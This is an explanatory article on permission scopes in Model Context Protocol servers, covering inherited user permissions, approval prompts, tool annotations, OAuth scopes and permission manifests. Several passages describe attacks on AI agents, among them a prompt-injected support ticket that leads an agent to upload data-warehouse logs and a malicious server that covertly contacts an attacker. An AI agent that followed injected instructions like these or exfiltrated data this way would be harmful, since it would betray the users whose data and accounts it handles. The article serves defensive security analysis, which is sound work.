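# Permission scopes declared by MCP tools: command execution, filesystem and network access, and why scanners flag broad ones

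## How MCP servers run and whose permissions they use

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open standard that connects AI applications to other programs and to data. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, released it in November 2024. Before that, a developer who wanted a language model to search a database or read a calendar usually wrote a custom connection for each application. With MCP, the developer writes an MCP server, a program that offers tools to an AI agent, and any application that supports the protocol can use it. An agent here is a language model that repeatedly requests an action, receives the result and decides what to do next. A tool is a function the server provides, such as looking up the weather or saving a file.

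MCP servers are now common on developers' computers. *Detecting Shadow AI* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) cites a vendor's data on nearly 10,000 developer environments, in which 50.8% of developers had at least one MCP server installed.

Many servers start other programs (exec), read and write files (filesystem), or open network connections (network). A permission scope is one of these kinds of access together with its limits, meaning which commands, paths or hosts it covers.

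The core protocol has no field for declaring a tool's permissions. According to Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), a tool definition can contain a name, title, description, icons, input and output schemas, and optional annotations, which are hints about behaviour that a client must not trust unless it trusts the server. So the "declared permissions" shown in a directory or scan report come from either a manifest, which is a file shipped with the server that lists the access it needs, or a static scanner, which infers the access from the server's code and descriptions without running it.

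### One tool call from start to finish

Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026) divides the work between hosts, clients and servers. The host is the application that runs the agent, such as Claude Desktop. It runs a separate client for each server, and each client communicates only with its own server.

Model Context Protocol's tutorial *Connect to local MCP servers* shows how to set up a file server for Claude Desktop. The user edits a settings file so that Claude Desktop runs `npx`, a launcher for JavaScript packages, with the name of the server package and two folders, Desktop and Downloads, as arguments. Claude Desktop then starts the server every time the user opens it. The server is an ordinary process that exchanges messages with the client over its standard input and output. Model Context Protocol's *Overview* (2026) calls this arrangement stdio.

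The client sends a `tools/list` request, and the server replies with each tool's name, description and arguments. Until July 2026, the client and server had to complete a handshake first. Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) records that the current revision removed this step. Each request now carries its own version and capability information. The host passes the tool descriptions to the model, which chooses between tools largely based on them.

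If a user asks which files in the Downloads folder relate to work, the model cannot open the folder itself. It produces a request with the name of a tool, here one that lists a directory, and the arguments, here the folder's path. The host may then pause and show the request to the user. Claude Desktop does this before every file operation in the tutorial, but the protocol does not require all hosts to do so. The Model Context Protocol rules for tools say there "SHOULD" always be a human who can deny a call, and in specifications that word marks a recommendation. The overview of the previous revision, Model Context Protocol's *Specification* (2025), says hosts "must" obtain consent before they invoke any tool, but the word is in lower case, and under the document's own convention such words have formal force only in capitals.

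If the user agrees, the client sends `tools/call` with the tool's name and arguments. The server runs its code and returns a result, in this case a list of file names. The host adds the result to the model's context, the text that the model works from, and the model either answers or requests another tool call. *AgentBound* (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that documents a code base in this way. The agent reads the source files through one server, fetches web pages about a programming interface through another, and writes a README file. It stops when the model gives a final answer or when it reaches a limit on time or number of calls.

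Tool results also give attackers a way in. The model receives user instructions and tool results as text in the same context and cannot reliably tell which to follow. Attackers can exploit this through prompt injection, which is text in content an agent reads that makes the agent follow an attacker's instructions. *Securing the Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (Errico, Ngiam and Sojan, 2025) gives the example of a customer's support ticket that asks for help with a bug and says that debugging it requires collecting the logs from every data warehouse within reach and uploading them to an outside address. An agent that handles tickets may treat this as part of its job, so the attacker doesn't need access to the agent or its settings.

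### Whose permissions a local server has

An operating system generally decides what a program may do based on the account it runs under. Claude Desktop runs under the user's account and starts the file server, so the file server runs under that account too. The server's ambient permissions are everything that account may do, which it inherits without anyone granting them to it specifically. The Model Context Protocol tutorial warns that the server "runs with your user account permissions" and can do any file operation that the user could do by hand.

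The two folders in the settings file limit the server's access only if the server's own code enforces that limit. If that code has a bug, or its author never meant it to respect the list, the operating system will generally still let the server open any file that the user can open.

Canale and Soulis describe a running agent as a tree of processes, with the host at the root, the servers below it, and the shells and browsers that the servers drive below them. Each process inherits the user's rights from the one above it. Unless something confines it, a server built to fetch weather reports can therefore read the user's SSH keys, the files a developer uses to log in to other machines.

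Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* gives examples of what can go wrong with a local server, including a start-up command that also uploads the user's private key. It requires a client that offers one-click installation to show the full command, mark it as dangerous and wait for the user's approval. It only recommends the measures that would reduce the server's access, including starting it with restricted access to files and network and running it in a sandbox, which blocks access outside a set policy.

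### What an approval prompt limits

When a user clicks "allow", the client sends one message to the server. The click doesn't change what the server process can access before, during or after the call.

Bühler and colleagues discuss a malicious "Google Maps" server whose code does something other than what the user approves. The user sees a request to look up a place's details, with the place's identifier as the argument. The tool's name, description and arguments all look normal, so even a more careful user would have approved the call. But the function assembles a second address from a list of character codes and contacts the attacker's machine instead of Google's.

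Some of a server's code also runs without any tool call. The host starts the server when the application opens, so a malicious package can act before the user types anything. According to the US National Security Agency's guidance, *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026), a connected server can often gain new capabilities or reach new data without new approval, and users often do not learn of the change.

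Approval is more useful when the server is honest and the model has gone wrong, for instance after a prompt injection. The user can then see that a path or command has nothing to do with the task and refuse it. But users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, approve 97% of permission prompts, according to the company's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most of those prompts are probably harmless, so this figure doesn't show how often users would refuse a dangerous one. To test that, Anthropic ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers and replaced one prompt in each session with a plainly dangerous command. The testers stopped 143 of the commands, or 13.6%. They stopped about 17% early in a session and about 5% after fifty or more prompts. They were not working on their own projects, which may have made them less careful, but that would not obviously explain the fall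 over the course of a session.

In October 2026 the same company announced that an automated check would replace the prompts by default for new sessions in most Claude apps on several of its plans. In the experiment, this check blocked 89% of the dangerous commands, far more than the testers did. But it only evaluates what the agent asks for. It doesn't restrict the server process, so a server whose code does something other than what the call describes still has the user's permissions.

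### Remote servers

A remote server runs on a computer that its operator controls, and the client sends it messages over the internet as HTTP requests. According to Anthropic, Claude connects to remote servers from the company's own infrastructure, so the server needs no connection to the user's machine. If a remote server runs shell commands or reads files, it does so on the operator's computer. It cannot read the user's disk, but the agent may send it data from there.

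A user who connects to a remote MCP server gives it access to an account. In the procedure in Model Context Protocol's *Connect to remote MCP Servers*, the user enters the server's address, signs in, and can then switch individual tools on or off. Sign-in often uses OAuth, a standard that lets one program use an account with another service without having the password. The limits on that use are also called "scopes". An OAuth scope is a label on an access token, such as `files:*`, that governs what the service will do for whoever holds the token. Exec, filesystem and network permission scopes concern what a process can do on the computer where it runs, which an OAuth scope does not restrict.

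OAuth scopes can also be too broad. The NSA cites the GitHub MCP server, which users give blanket access to act on their behalf. Its tools can then read and write in both private and public repositories, and a compromised tool can copy private material into public repositories. The Model Context Protocol security guide warns against wildcard scopes because anyone who steals such a token gets all the access it grants at once. It advises starting with a minimal set of scopes and requesting more when an operation first needs them.

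Many local servers also hold a token for an online service, so a fault in one of them exposes both the user's computer and the user's account. The service receives only the server's credentials, which don't identify the agent or program that prompted the request. Huang, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Give Them an Inch and They Will Take a Mile*, analysed 6,137 MCP servers and classed 2,846 (46.4%) as insecure because they either had no authorization check or applied an earlier authorization to later calls regardless of who made them.

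### What "broad" means

Least privilege is the rule that a program gets only the access its job needs. This limits the attack surface, the set of points where an attacker can get in or do damage. Errico and colleagues describe a product manager who connects one agent to a data warehouse, two project trackers, an email account and a customer support system. Each connection is useful on its own, but with all of them in place, hostile text in any one system can lead the agent to the data in all the others.

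People can mean three things when they call a server's access "broad". The first is that a scope has no limit within its kind, so the server can open any path, contact any host or run any command. The second is that the server has many kinds of access at once. A server that can read one folder, contact one host and run one program is tightly limited in each, but it can send data from the folder to the host. The third is that the access exceeds what the job requires. Even permission to read a single folder of documents is too broad for a weather server, because it doesn't need to read documents.

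These meanings can conflict. A backup program has to read every file the user owns, so its filesystem scope has no limit and still fits the job. The difference matters for scanners because each meaning requires different evidence. An unlimited path, or a combination of exec and network, may be visible in the code or the manifest. To determine that access is excessive, a scanner also needs information about the server's purpose, and often the only source is the description its author wrote.

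### The comparison with Android

Android phones have a more developed permission system. An app comes with a manifest that lists the permissions it wants, such as access to the camera or the user's location, and the operating system checks the app's attempts to use them. Huang and colleagues stress that the operating system itself performs this check in the same way for every app, so it does not depend on how well or how honestly a developer wrote the code.

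The core of MCP has neither a permission list nor a check to enforce one. Bühler and colleagues, whose AgentBound framework borrows from the Android model, point out that the protocol defines messages and roles but leaves safety to the applications and the engineers who build them. MCP also could not simply copy Android. Huang and colleagues note that MCP tools do many things besides using system resources, including actions specific to one application, and that a single permission interface could not cover them all uniformly. Android developers also have a standard toolkit with built-in permission functions, while the author of an MCP server writes the authorization logic from scratch or leaves it out. A developer can still add a manifest to an MCP server, but until a host or an operating system enforces it, a local server keeps every permission the user has.

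## What the protocol lets a tool declare about itself

MCP has no field for declaring command execution, filesystem access or network access, but five parts of the current revision, dated 28 July 2026, can express something similar to a permission. Of these, only OAuth scopes come with a required authorization check, and they apply only to remote servers.

| Where | Who writes it | Who reads it | What enforces it |
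|---|---|---|---|
| Tool contract | The server's author | The client and the model | The server's own code checks the arguments |
| Tool annotations | The server's author | The client | Nothing |
| Roots (deprecated) | The client, usually from the user's choice of folders | The server | Nothing |
| OAuth scopes | The server names them and the user grants them | The client, the authorization server and the MCP server | The MCP server checks the token on each request |
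| `_meta` | Either side | Any program that knows the key | Nothing |

### The tool contract

A tool's contract consists of its name, description and argument schema. The Model Context Protocol's rules for tools include an example named `execute_sql`, with the description "Execute SQL on Google Cloud Spanner" and two text arguments, `region` and `query`. A reader can infer from this that the server contacts a Google database service, but not which tables the server can reach or whether a query may delete them.

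A schema can restrict an argument, for example to three permitted folders, and the protocol requires servers to validate all tool inputs. This limits what the model can request, but the code behind the tool can still open other folders.

Under the July revision, each HTTP request to a remote server has the tool's name in a header, so a gateway between the client and the server can authorize calls without reading the message body (Model Context Protocol, 2026). A company could allow `search` and block `delete_file` for its staff. But the server's author chooses those names, and nothing ensures that they describe what the code does.

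A server may change its tool list over time, and it should notify only clients that have subscribed to these changes. The tool description a user read at installation may therefore differ from the one the model reads later.

### The four annotation hints

The protocol has included annotations since March 2025. They consist of a display title and four true-or-false hints. The table gives each hint's meaning and default, as stated in Model Context Protocol's *v2026_07_28*, the message definitions in the official Python toolkit.

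| Hint | Meaning when true | Default |
|---|---|---|
| `readOnlyHint` | The tool does not modify its environment | false |
| `destructiveHint` | The tool may make destructive changes (when false, it only adds things) | true |
| `idempotentHint` | Repeating a call with the same arguments has no further effect | false |
| `openWorldHint` | The tool may interact with an "open world" of external entities | true |

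`destructiveHint` and `idempotentHint` have a meaning only when `readOnlyHint` is false.

Each hint defaults to the more cautious value, so a client should treat a tool without annotations like one whose author has declared the riskiest value for all four. Changing any hint from its default makes the tool look safer, which gives an author with something to hide a reason to add hints. A careful client already assumes the risks that an honest author would declare.

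Hungerford, Morrow and Chang (2026) note in *Tool Annotations as Risk Vocabulary*, a post on the Model Context Protocol blog, that many servers come without annotations and that clients differ in how strictly they apply the defaults. In the Python definitions, a missing hint arrives as an empty value and the default appears only in a code comment, so it is easy to write a client that treats the empty value as false. Such a client would class an unannotated tool as non-destructive and closed to the outside world, the opposite of what the specification intends.

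### What a client can conclude from one definition

The definition below is for an imaginary tool that fetches web pages. It leaves out the two hints that have no meaning for a read-only tool.

```json
{
  "name": "capture_page",
  "title": "Web page reader",
  "description": "Open a web page in a browser and return its text",
  "inputSchema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "url": {
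        "type": "string",
        "description": "Address of the page"
      }
    },
    "required": ["url"]
  },
  "annotations": {
    "readOnlyHint": true,
    "openWorldHint": true
  }
}
```

The client can't learn from the hints whether the tool executes commands. The words "in a browser" suggest that the server starts another program, but the author could have described the same code as "Return the text of a web page", which gives no sign of this.

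`readOnlyHint` suggests that the tool doesn't change the user's files, but it doesn't specify which files the tool reads. A tool that returned the user's SSH keys could accurately be labeled with the same hint.

The client can learn from `openWorldHint` that a tool probably contacts outside systems, but not which ones or in which direction data flows. Even a tool for reading the web can send data out, because the server has to send a page's address to the website to fetch it, and a prompt injection can lead an agent to put private text in that address. `openWorldHint` has the same value for this tool as for one that posts messages publicly.

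Authors also disagree about where the open world begins. The Python definitions give web search as an example of an open world and a memory tool as an example of a closed one. *Tool Annotations*, documentation from the sales software company Outreach, sets the hint to true for every Outreach tool because they all reach the company's own backend. When all of a server's tools have the same value, the hint can't help a client tell them apart. Hungerford and colleagues accept that the boundary depends on the deployment, and can be the edge of the user's computer for one server and the edge of the company's network for another.

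The hints also describe a tool as a whole, not each call to it. *SEP-1862* (SamMorrowDrums, 2025) gives the example of a `manage_files` tool that can both read and delete. (SamMorrowDrums is the account of Sam Morrow of GitHub, one of the three people who wrote the post on annotations.) The tool has to declare itself destructive even though many calls only read, so users get confirmation requests they don't need. The problem is worse for a general shell tool, whose accurate hints are the four defaults. Those hints would also fit a tool that deletes the oldest remaining entry in an online calendar each time the agent calls it.

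### Roots

The client sends roots to the server. A root is the `file://` address of a folder or file that the client identifies as relevant, such as `file:///home/user/projects/myproject`. The client typically takes it from the workspace or project the user has opened. The server can request the list of roots during a tool call, and the client then repeats the call with the list included.

This resembles a filesystem scope, and the official TypeScript guide, Model Context Protocol's *Provide roots*, describes a root as "a boundary" for the server's file operations. However, the specification, Model Context Protocol's *Roots* (2026), calls roots "informational guidance rather than an access-control mechanism". Servers should respect roots, but the protocol doesn't enforce this. Roots can keep a compliant server from searching the wrong project, but a malicious server can ignore them.

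The July revision deprecated roots. They still work, but they become eligible for removal in the first revision released on or after 28 July 2027 (Model Context Protocol, *Deprecated Features*, 2026). In *Deprecate Roots, Sampling, and Logging*, Van Gent (2026) argued that few clients supported roots, few servers relied on them, and they were less useful because they were purely informational. Van Gent also expected deprecation to improve security, because roots reveal information about the user's filesystem that a server could use to look for files outside the intended folders.

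Developers should now pass folders to a server as tool arguments, resource addresses or settings, as in the Claude Desktop example. This is more explicit than a root but no more binding, since the server's code still has to enforce the limit. The protocol never had an equivalent of roots for commands or network hosts.

### OAuth scopes

An OAuth scope limits what a client may ask of a remote server. Authorization is optional in MCP, and Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) defines it only for connections over HTTP. A local server that uses stdio should take its credentials from its environment instead, so OAuth scopes don't cover these servers, which run with the user's own permissions.

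Suppose a client contacts a remote MCP file server without a token. The file server refuses with HTTP status 401 and should name the scope the client needs, such as `files:read`. The client then sends the user to an authorization server. Once the user approves, the client receives an access token, which it attaches to every later request. The file server must check that the token is valid and was issued for that file server. If the agent then tries to save a file, the file server should refuse with status 403 and name the missing scope, `files:write`. The client can return to the authorization server for a token that covers both scopes, which is called step-up authorization.

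This procedure can produce broader tokens than necessary. If the first refusal doesn't name a scope, the client requests every scope the server lists under `scopes_supported`. According to the specification, this list is meant to hold the minimum for basic use, but if a server's author lists every available scope there, these clients will request them all.

Each step-up adds to the scopes the client already has, so the token grants more access as the agent does more kinds of work. If a client instead swapped `files:read` for `files:write`, its next attempt to read would fail and it would have to request authorization again. WunderGraph's *MCP Scope Step-Up Authorization* describes an endless loop that the company ran into with a client that didn't accumulate scopes.

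Scopes also don't match tools one to one. While trying to add scope requests to GitHub's MCP server, Morrow wanted users to reach public repositories without the broad `repo` scope, which the server would request only when they opened a private one. This was impossible with one scope per tool, so the server had to request access to everything, even from users who only wanted public code. *feat(server): OAuth scope challenge support (step-up auth)* (SamMorrowDrums, March 2026) proposed toolkit code that lets server developers list the scopes each tool needs and checks the token before the tool runs. This check would constrain the caller but not the server process.

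### The `_meta` field

Clients and servers can attach extra information to their messages in a field called `_meta`, and tool definitions have this field too. Keys in `_meta` usually start with a reversed domain name, so that two organizations don't use the same key for different things. Some prefixes, such as `io.modelcontextprotocol/`, are reserved for MCP.

A server's author could use the `_meta` field to declare a network scope today, for example by setting a key named `com.example/allowed-hosts` to a list of two hosts. The protocol would accept it, but a client that didn't recognize the key would ignore it. Hungerford and colleagues therefore recommend `_meta` mainly where the same organization runs both the server and the client. They also suggest using it to test an idea in production before proposing a protocol change.

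Servers should also use `_meta` to give their own name and version. Model Context Protocol's overview of the base protocol warns that these are self-reported and unverified, and that implementations should not rely on them for security decisions. So a client has to use other evidence, such as where the package came from, to decide whether to trust a server.

### The dispute over untrusted hints

When developers reviewed the original proposal for annotations, MCP co-creator Justin Spahr-Summers agreed that the information would be very useful if clients could trust it, but wondered "how a client makes use of this flag knowing that it's not trustable". For example, a client mainly uses `readOnlyHint` to decide whether it can skip a confirmation, and skipping is safe only if the hint is true. A malicious server can mark a tool that deletes files as read-only.

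Basil Hosmer, who also took part in the review, went further and argued that clients should ignore all annotations from untrusted servers, even the display title. Hosmer was most concerned about the hints that describe what a tool does. A client that follows this advice can't be fooled by a false hint, but it also gets no help from accurate hints on unfamiliar servers.

As a compromise, the developers called every annotation a hint, required clients to distrust hints by default, and let clients rely more on hints from servers they have reason to trust. The toolkits' wording is close to Hosmer's position. In the C# toolkit, Model Context Protocol's *Class ToolAnnotations* advises that clients "should never make tool use decisions" based on hints from untrusted servers.

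All of this depends on how a client decides which servers to trust. According to Hungerford and colleagues, most clients trust any server the user installs. If a user installs a package from an unknown author, the client therefore trusts its hints too, so the compromise offers little protection against the malicious server that Spahr-Summers and Hosmer had in mind. It works much better for a company that runs its own servers behind a sign-in, because the people who write the hints and the people who rely on them work for the same organization.

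### Hint or contract

One question Hungerford and colleagues suggest for judging a new annotation is whether the proposal is for a hint or a contract. A hint informs a decision and should remain useful even if some servers get it wrong. If an annotation is useful only when it is true, the proposal is for a contract, and something has to enforce it. They would put contracts in the authorization layer, the transport or the runtime rather than in annotations.

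A display title works well as a hint, since the worst outcome is a bad label. `readOnlyHint` is harder to justify as a hint because, as Hungerford and colleagues concede, a client can't act on it when it comes from an untrusted server.

A permission scope is a contract. The statement that a tool contacts only one host is valuable because it means that data can't go anywhere else. If the statement is false, the user is worse off than with no statement, because they may take less care. The same applies to a list of folders or commands. Hungerford and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about data theft, and would rely on network controls or a sandbox for any guarantee against it.

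Hints can still inform a decision alongside other signals. A policy engine, a program that applies an organization's rules to each call, could compare hints with those signals and block open-world tools once a session has accessed private data. That would address the dangerous combination of private data, untrusted content and outward communication, which no hint on a single tool can reveal.

### The open proposals

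Changes to MCP go through numbered Specification Enhancement Proposals (SEPs). Each has the status "proposal" until it gets a sponsor, and then it becomes a "draft". In March 2026, Hungerford and colleagues listed five SEPs that concern annotations.

| SEP | Subject | Status in March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 1913 | Trust and sensitivity annotations | Draft |
| 1984 | Comprehensive tool annotations for governance and user experience | Draft |
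| 1561 | `unsafeOutputHint` | Proposal |
| 1560 | `secretHint` | Proposal |
| 1487 | `trustedHint` | Proposal |

None of the five is in the Model Context Protocol's index of accepted and final SEPs, which has entries dated as late as October 2026. The published list of changes in the July revision includes nothing about tool annotations either.

SEP-1913, written by people at GitHub and OpenAI, would add annotations to tool call results. A server could mark a result as sensitive or private, as coming from the open world, or as a sign of malicious activity, and the marks would stay with the data as the agent worked. Before the agent called a tool that sends messages, a client could then detect that it had read private data. An experimental Python library for the proposal (kapil8811, *added initial scaffolding files with python ref SDK*) would also let servers declare where inputs and outputs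 go. These declarations would be closer to a network scope than any of the four existing hints, but the server's author would still be the one supplying them.

Jonathan Hefner, an MCP maintainer, raised a more basic objection to an early draft of what became SEP-1984. He couldn't see how a client would behave differently when it received the new annotations.

Morrow's SEP-1862 addresses the `manage_files` problem. Before a call, the client would send the intended arguments to the server in a `tools/resolve` request, and the server would return a definition with hints for that particular call. For a read, the hints would mark the call as read-only and non-destructive. This would reduce unnecessary prompts, but a client would have no more reason to trust these hints than the original ones, since both come from the same server.

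An Interest Group now reviews these ideas together. Model Context Protocol's *Tool Annotations Charter*, adopted in April 2026, names Morrow and OpenAI's Robert Reichel as facilitators and lists other participants from GitHub, Microsoft, Cloudflare and Nordstrom. The group can make recommendations but can't change the specification. Its agenda includes draft SEPs 1862, 1913 and 1984, another draft on model preferences, and the question of whether hints should be able to change between calls. No title on the agenda refers to commands, files or network hosts.

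### How much clients use the hints

In March 2026, clients most often used annotations to decide when to ask for confirmation. Hungerford and colleagues knew of no client that let users filter tools by annotation or showed the hints in its approval prompts. The closest feature in production was the read-only mode of GitHub's server, which about 17% of users had switched on. That suggests some demand for a simple limit, but it doesn't show that clients act on hints, because the server itself leaves out the tools that make changes.

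Some clients and intermediaries do more with the hints. *MCP Tool Annotations as Risk Vocabulary* (2026) describes how Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding agent for the command line, uses them in its approval decisions. Dumbris's *Deep Dive* (2026) presents MCPProxy, a program that sits between agents and servers and uses the hints to sort calls into read, write and destructive levels, so that an organization can give an agent only the level it needs. StackOne's *MCP Tool Annotations* (2026), from a company that sells connections to business software, names Claude, ChatGPT Enterprise, Glean and Copilot as agents that can use hints to decide which calls need a human.

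These systems can use only the hints that servers supply, and Dumbris reports that most servers omit them. Even the official example server, Everything, had annotations on only one of its 18 tools until May 2026, when olaservo's *feat(everything): add tool-level annotations to get-annotated-message* was merged. Hungerford and colleagues attribute the uneven uptake partly to a split among users. Developers of autonomous agents see confirmations as friction and rely on sandboxes, while companies want more annotations than the protocol has.

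## Manifests that name command execution, files and network

A manifest can name the commands a server may run, the paths it may open and the hosts it may contact. MCP has no standard manifest format, so researchers, toolmakers and catalogue operators have designed their own. Some formats name specific paths and hosts, while others name only a kind of access, such as reading files, and the user chooses the path later.

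### One server, two manifests

A small, hypothetical local server called `notes-digest` has two tools. The first, `read_notes`, returns the text of the notes in a project folder. The model writes a summary, and the second, `post_summary`, sends it to a web service at `summaries.example.com`. The service requires a key, which the server reads from an environment variable, a named setting that a program receives when it starts.

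Either manifest below would cover this server. Both follow the layout in mcp-scan's *MCP Permission Inference Specification* (2025), which accompanies a static scanner for MCP servers. A lone asterisk means any value.

The broad version:

```json
{
  "mcp": {
    "name": "notes-digest",
    "version": "1.0.0",
    "permissions": {
      "exec": ["*"],
      "filesystem": { "read": ["*"], "write": ["*"] },
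      "network": { "outbound": ["*"] },
      "env": ["SUMMARY_API_KEY"]
    }
  }
}
```

The narrow version:

```json
{
  "mcp": {
    "name": "notes-digest",
    "version": "1.0.0",
    "permissions": {
      "filesystem": { "read": ["/home/ana/project/notes/*"] },
      "network": { "outbound": ["summaries.example.com"] },
      "env": ["SUMMARY_API_KEY"]
    }
  }
}
```

An author can write the broad manifest without meaning harm, for example because the tool searches the notes with a shell command, lets users keep their notes anywhere and allows for other web services. To use the narrow manifest, the author has to read the files with ordinary library functions and commit to one host.

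The path in the narrow manifest exists only on the computer of a user called Ana, and the server's author can't know where other people keep their notes. Someone therefore has to fill in the paths for each installation. The host is the same for everyone, so an author can often set the hosts in advance.

The mcp-scan specification has eight categories: exec, filesystem, network, environment variables, databases, secrets, language model services and "eval", which means running code that the server assembles at runtime. An exec declaration lists command names without arguments, such as `ls` and `cat`, so it can undo a careful filesystem entry. For example, `cat` prints any file it is given, so if `notes-digest` declared `cat` as well as its notes folder, it could read files outside that folder unless something also confined the command.

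### The AgentManifest vocabulary

AgentManifest is the declaration format in Bühler and colleagues' AgentBound framework. To build its vocabulary, they searched the literature on applications of AI agents, kept 11 of the 23 papers they found, and extracted 16 uses, including tutoring, legal drafting and security monitoring. They broke each use down into technical actions and matched each action to the closest Android permission. For example, they matched retrieving a web page to `INTERNET`.

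They then compared the result with the macOS permission system, because MCP servers mostly run on desktop computers. They dropped permissions tied to phone hardware, such as body sensors, and merged overlapping ones, such as precise and approximate location. They also added access that desktop programs need but that was not covered by the 16 uses, such as environment variables, process management and the clipboard. The exec entry probably comes from this last step, since none of the Android permissions they had matched to the uses covers running a command.

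The published vocabulary has 18 entries, of which six concern commands, files and ordinary network connections.

| Entry | What it covers |
|---|---|
| `mcp.ac.system.exec` | Running operating system commands, including through a shell |
| `mcp.ac.filesystem.read` | Reading files or directories |
| `mcp.ac.filesystem.write` | Writing or creating files |
| `mcp.ac.filesystem.delete` | Deleting files or directories |
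| `mcp.ac.network.client` | Outgoing network access |
| `mcp.ac.network.server` | Accepting incoming connections |

The other twelve cover environment variables, control of other processes, Bluetooth, the camera, the microphone, the speaker, the screen, location, notifications and the clipboard. Databases have no entry, so a server that queries one declares network or file access.

To check for gaps in AgentManifest's vocabulary, Bühler and colleagues also had software describe the same servers with Android's full permission list. A few servers then appeared to need phone permissions such as reading text messages. These servers sent commands to a connected phone through a developer tool, the Android Debug Bridge, so they needed shell access, which AgentManifest covers with `mcp.ac.system.exec`. However, a user who sees only that entry wouldn't learn that the server can make a phone call.

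### From a kind of access to a path or host

An AgentManifest file contains a short description in English and a list of entries from the vocabulary. dortort (2026), in *agent-bound*, an independent and experimental reimplementation, writes it as JSON. In that layout, the manifest for `notes-digest` would be:

```json
{
  "description": "Reads project notes and posts a summary to one web service.",
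  "permissions": [
    "mcp.ac.filesystem.read",
    "mcp.ac.network.client",
    "mcp.ac.system.env.read"
  ]
}
```

The manifest lists what Bühler and colleagues call generic capabilities, which don't name a particular folder or web service. The server's author writes the list and ships the manifest with the server. When the server runs, the agent application reads the manifest and asks the user to approve a specific runtime permission for each capability. For file access, this is a directory and a mode, either read-only or read-write. For network access, it is an exact URL. AgentBox, the part of AgentBound that enforces the manifest, aborts if the agent asks for a kind of permission that the manifest doesn't include.

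The user of the researchers' code-documenting agent approves reading the source folder, writing the README file and fetching pages from one documentation site. If a server contacts only one service, its author can put the service's URL in the manifest, and the agent's developer can import it. Folders that differ from one run to the next need approval each time.

This solves the problem of Ana's folder, because nobody has to know the path in advance. But the manifest alone no longer shows whether access is broad. A version of `notes-digest` that reads the whole disk would have the same `mcp.ac.filesystem.read` entry as one that reads a single folder. Of the differences between the two mcp-scan manifests above, the list of generic capabilities would still show only exec and file writing. The rest depends on what the user approves, and in Anthropic's experiment, paid testers rarely stopped a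 dangerous request. Users might take more care when approving a folder at server start, because they do it less often than they would approve individual commands, but Bühler and colleagues didn't test this, and one tester gave the consent in their security experiments.

Commands are harder to narrow than paths. The examples in the AgentBound paper turn file and network capabilities, but not exec, into specific permissions. dortort's version lets the person who runs the server list the permitted commands, and its example permits `node` and `npx`. Both will run whatever JavaScript they receive, so a server with that list can still do almost anything a program can do. A list of only a single-purpose program would be a much tighter limit.

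### Generating manifests from code

Thousands of MCP servers exist without a manifest, so Bühler and colleagues built AgentManifestGen, which drafts one from a server's source code and documentation. An agent running OpenAI's gpt-5-mini goes through the repository and lists the capabilities the server needs, with a reason for each. It produces five drafts because the results vary between runs. A second agent, running gpt-5, combines them into a final manifest and can check the code again. The extra drafts mainly helped to remove capabilities the server didn't need. The software rejects any entry that isn't in the vocabulary. It also skips dependency files to limit the amount of text, which could make it harder to notice access that happens inside a third-party library.

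The researchers took the 300 servers with the most GitHub stars from PulseMCP, a directory that listed about 6,000 in September 2025, and could run this on 296 of them. The model fees came to $99.25, including those for a second set of manifests written with Android's vocabulary.

| Capability | Share of the 296 servers |
|---|---|
| Outgoing network access | 83.1% |
| Reading environment variables | 79.6% |
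| Reading files | 74.1% |
| Writing files | 49.3% |

Only a small minority of the servers needed exec, but at least 57% needed both outgoing network access and file reading, since the two shares add up to well over 100%. A list of generic capabilities therefore looks much the same for most popular servers, and the paths and hosts would be more useful for telling a risky server from a harmless one.

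These shares come from a model's reading of the code and depend on the permission vocabulary it uses. With Android's list, the same pipeline assigned internet access to 90.5% of the servers but permission to read storage to only 50.3%, 24 points lower than with AgentManifest. Android's storage permissions are narrower, which may explain much of the difference. In *My Credentials, Please*, Huang, Tang and colleagues (2026) flagged some kind of file access in 44.3% of the 4,806 servers they could run locally. Their sample went far beyond the most popular servers, and they derived the flags from summaries of the tools, so the two studies' figures don't contradict each other. But neither study gives a reliable estimate for MCP servers in general.

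Bühler and colleagues checked the generated manifests in two ways. They first asked the developers of 96 servers, through GitHub issues, whether the list of capabilities was correct and complete. About 74% didn't answer. Seventeen developers accepted the manifest, four rejected it and four were still discussing it.

The paper's abstract gives an accuracy of 80.9%, which appears to be 17 acceptances out of 21 verdicts. The 95% confidence interval is about 60% to 92%, assuming the developers who answered were typical of the rest. The paper also reports that the manifests missed nothing, because no developer named a missing capability, but a developer who replies "It's accurate, thanks" may not have searched the code for one.

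The developers also saw only the generic capabilities, so their answers don't show whether software can work out the right paths or hosts. One developer objected because the manifest requested access to environment variables in general, and wanted it limited to the variables the server uses. Another pointed out that a server didn't need to read files, since it only contacted online services. Some suggested separating required capabilities from optional ones, which would let a user refuse an extra feature without losing the whole server.

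For the second check, two of the researchers wrote manifests by hand for 48 servers, each spending eight hours on 24 of them. The generated manifests matched theirs on 787 of 816 entries, or 96.4%. The 816 entries cover 17 capabilities for each server, although the published vocabulary has 18. The 96.4% match is less impressive than it looks, because most servers need only a few capabilities and a manifest scores a match for each one it correctly leaves out. Based on the shares in the table above, a fixed manifest that listed network access, environment variables and file reading for every server would match about 90% of entries.

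By a stricter measure, 28 of the 48 manifests (58%) were entirely right. Another 14 had one error, and the worst, for a server called Clerk, had four. No server had two annotators, so it's also unclear how often two people would have agreed.

The researchers counted 23 of the 29 errors as omissions and six as extra capabilities. This is hard to reconcile with their reported precision of 0.94 and recall of 0.96, since so many omissions should have pushed recall below precision. Which kind of error is worse depends on how the manifest is used. If a host enforces it, an omission breaks a feature and somebody notices, while an extra capability causes no visible problem and leaves the server with access it doesn't need. If people only read the manifest, an omission is worse, because the server has access they don't know about.

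### Declaring permissions for each tool

A server's tools may need different access. In `notes-digest`, `read_notes` needs the folder and no network, while `post_summary` needs the network and no files.

capgate, a small open-source program, lets an author declare this with short strings attached to each tool. As Pkg Stats' *capgate* explains, each string gives a kind of access, an action and a scope. The two tools would have these declarations:

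```json
{
  "name": "notes-digest",
  "version": "1.0.0",
  "tools": [
    {
      "name": "read_notes",
      "capabilities": ["fs:read:/home/ana/project/notes/**"]
    },
    {
      "name": "post_summary",
      "capabilities": [
        "net:connect:summaries.example.com:443",
        "env:inject:SUMMARY_API_KEY"
      ]
    }
  ]
}
```

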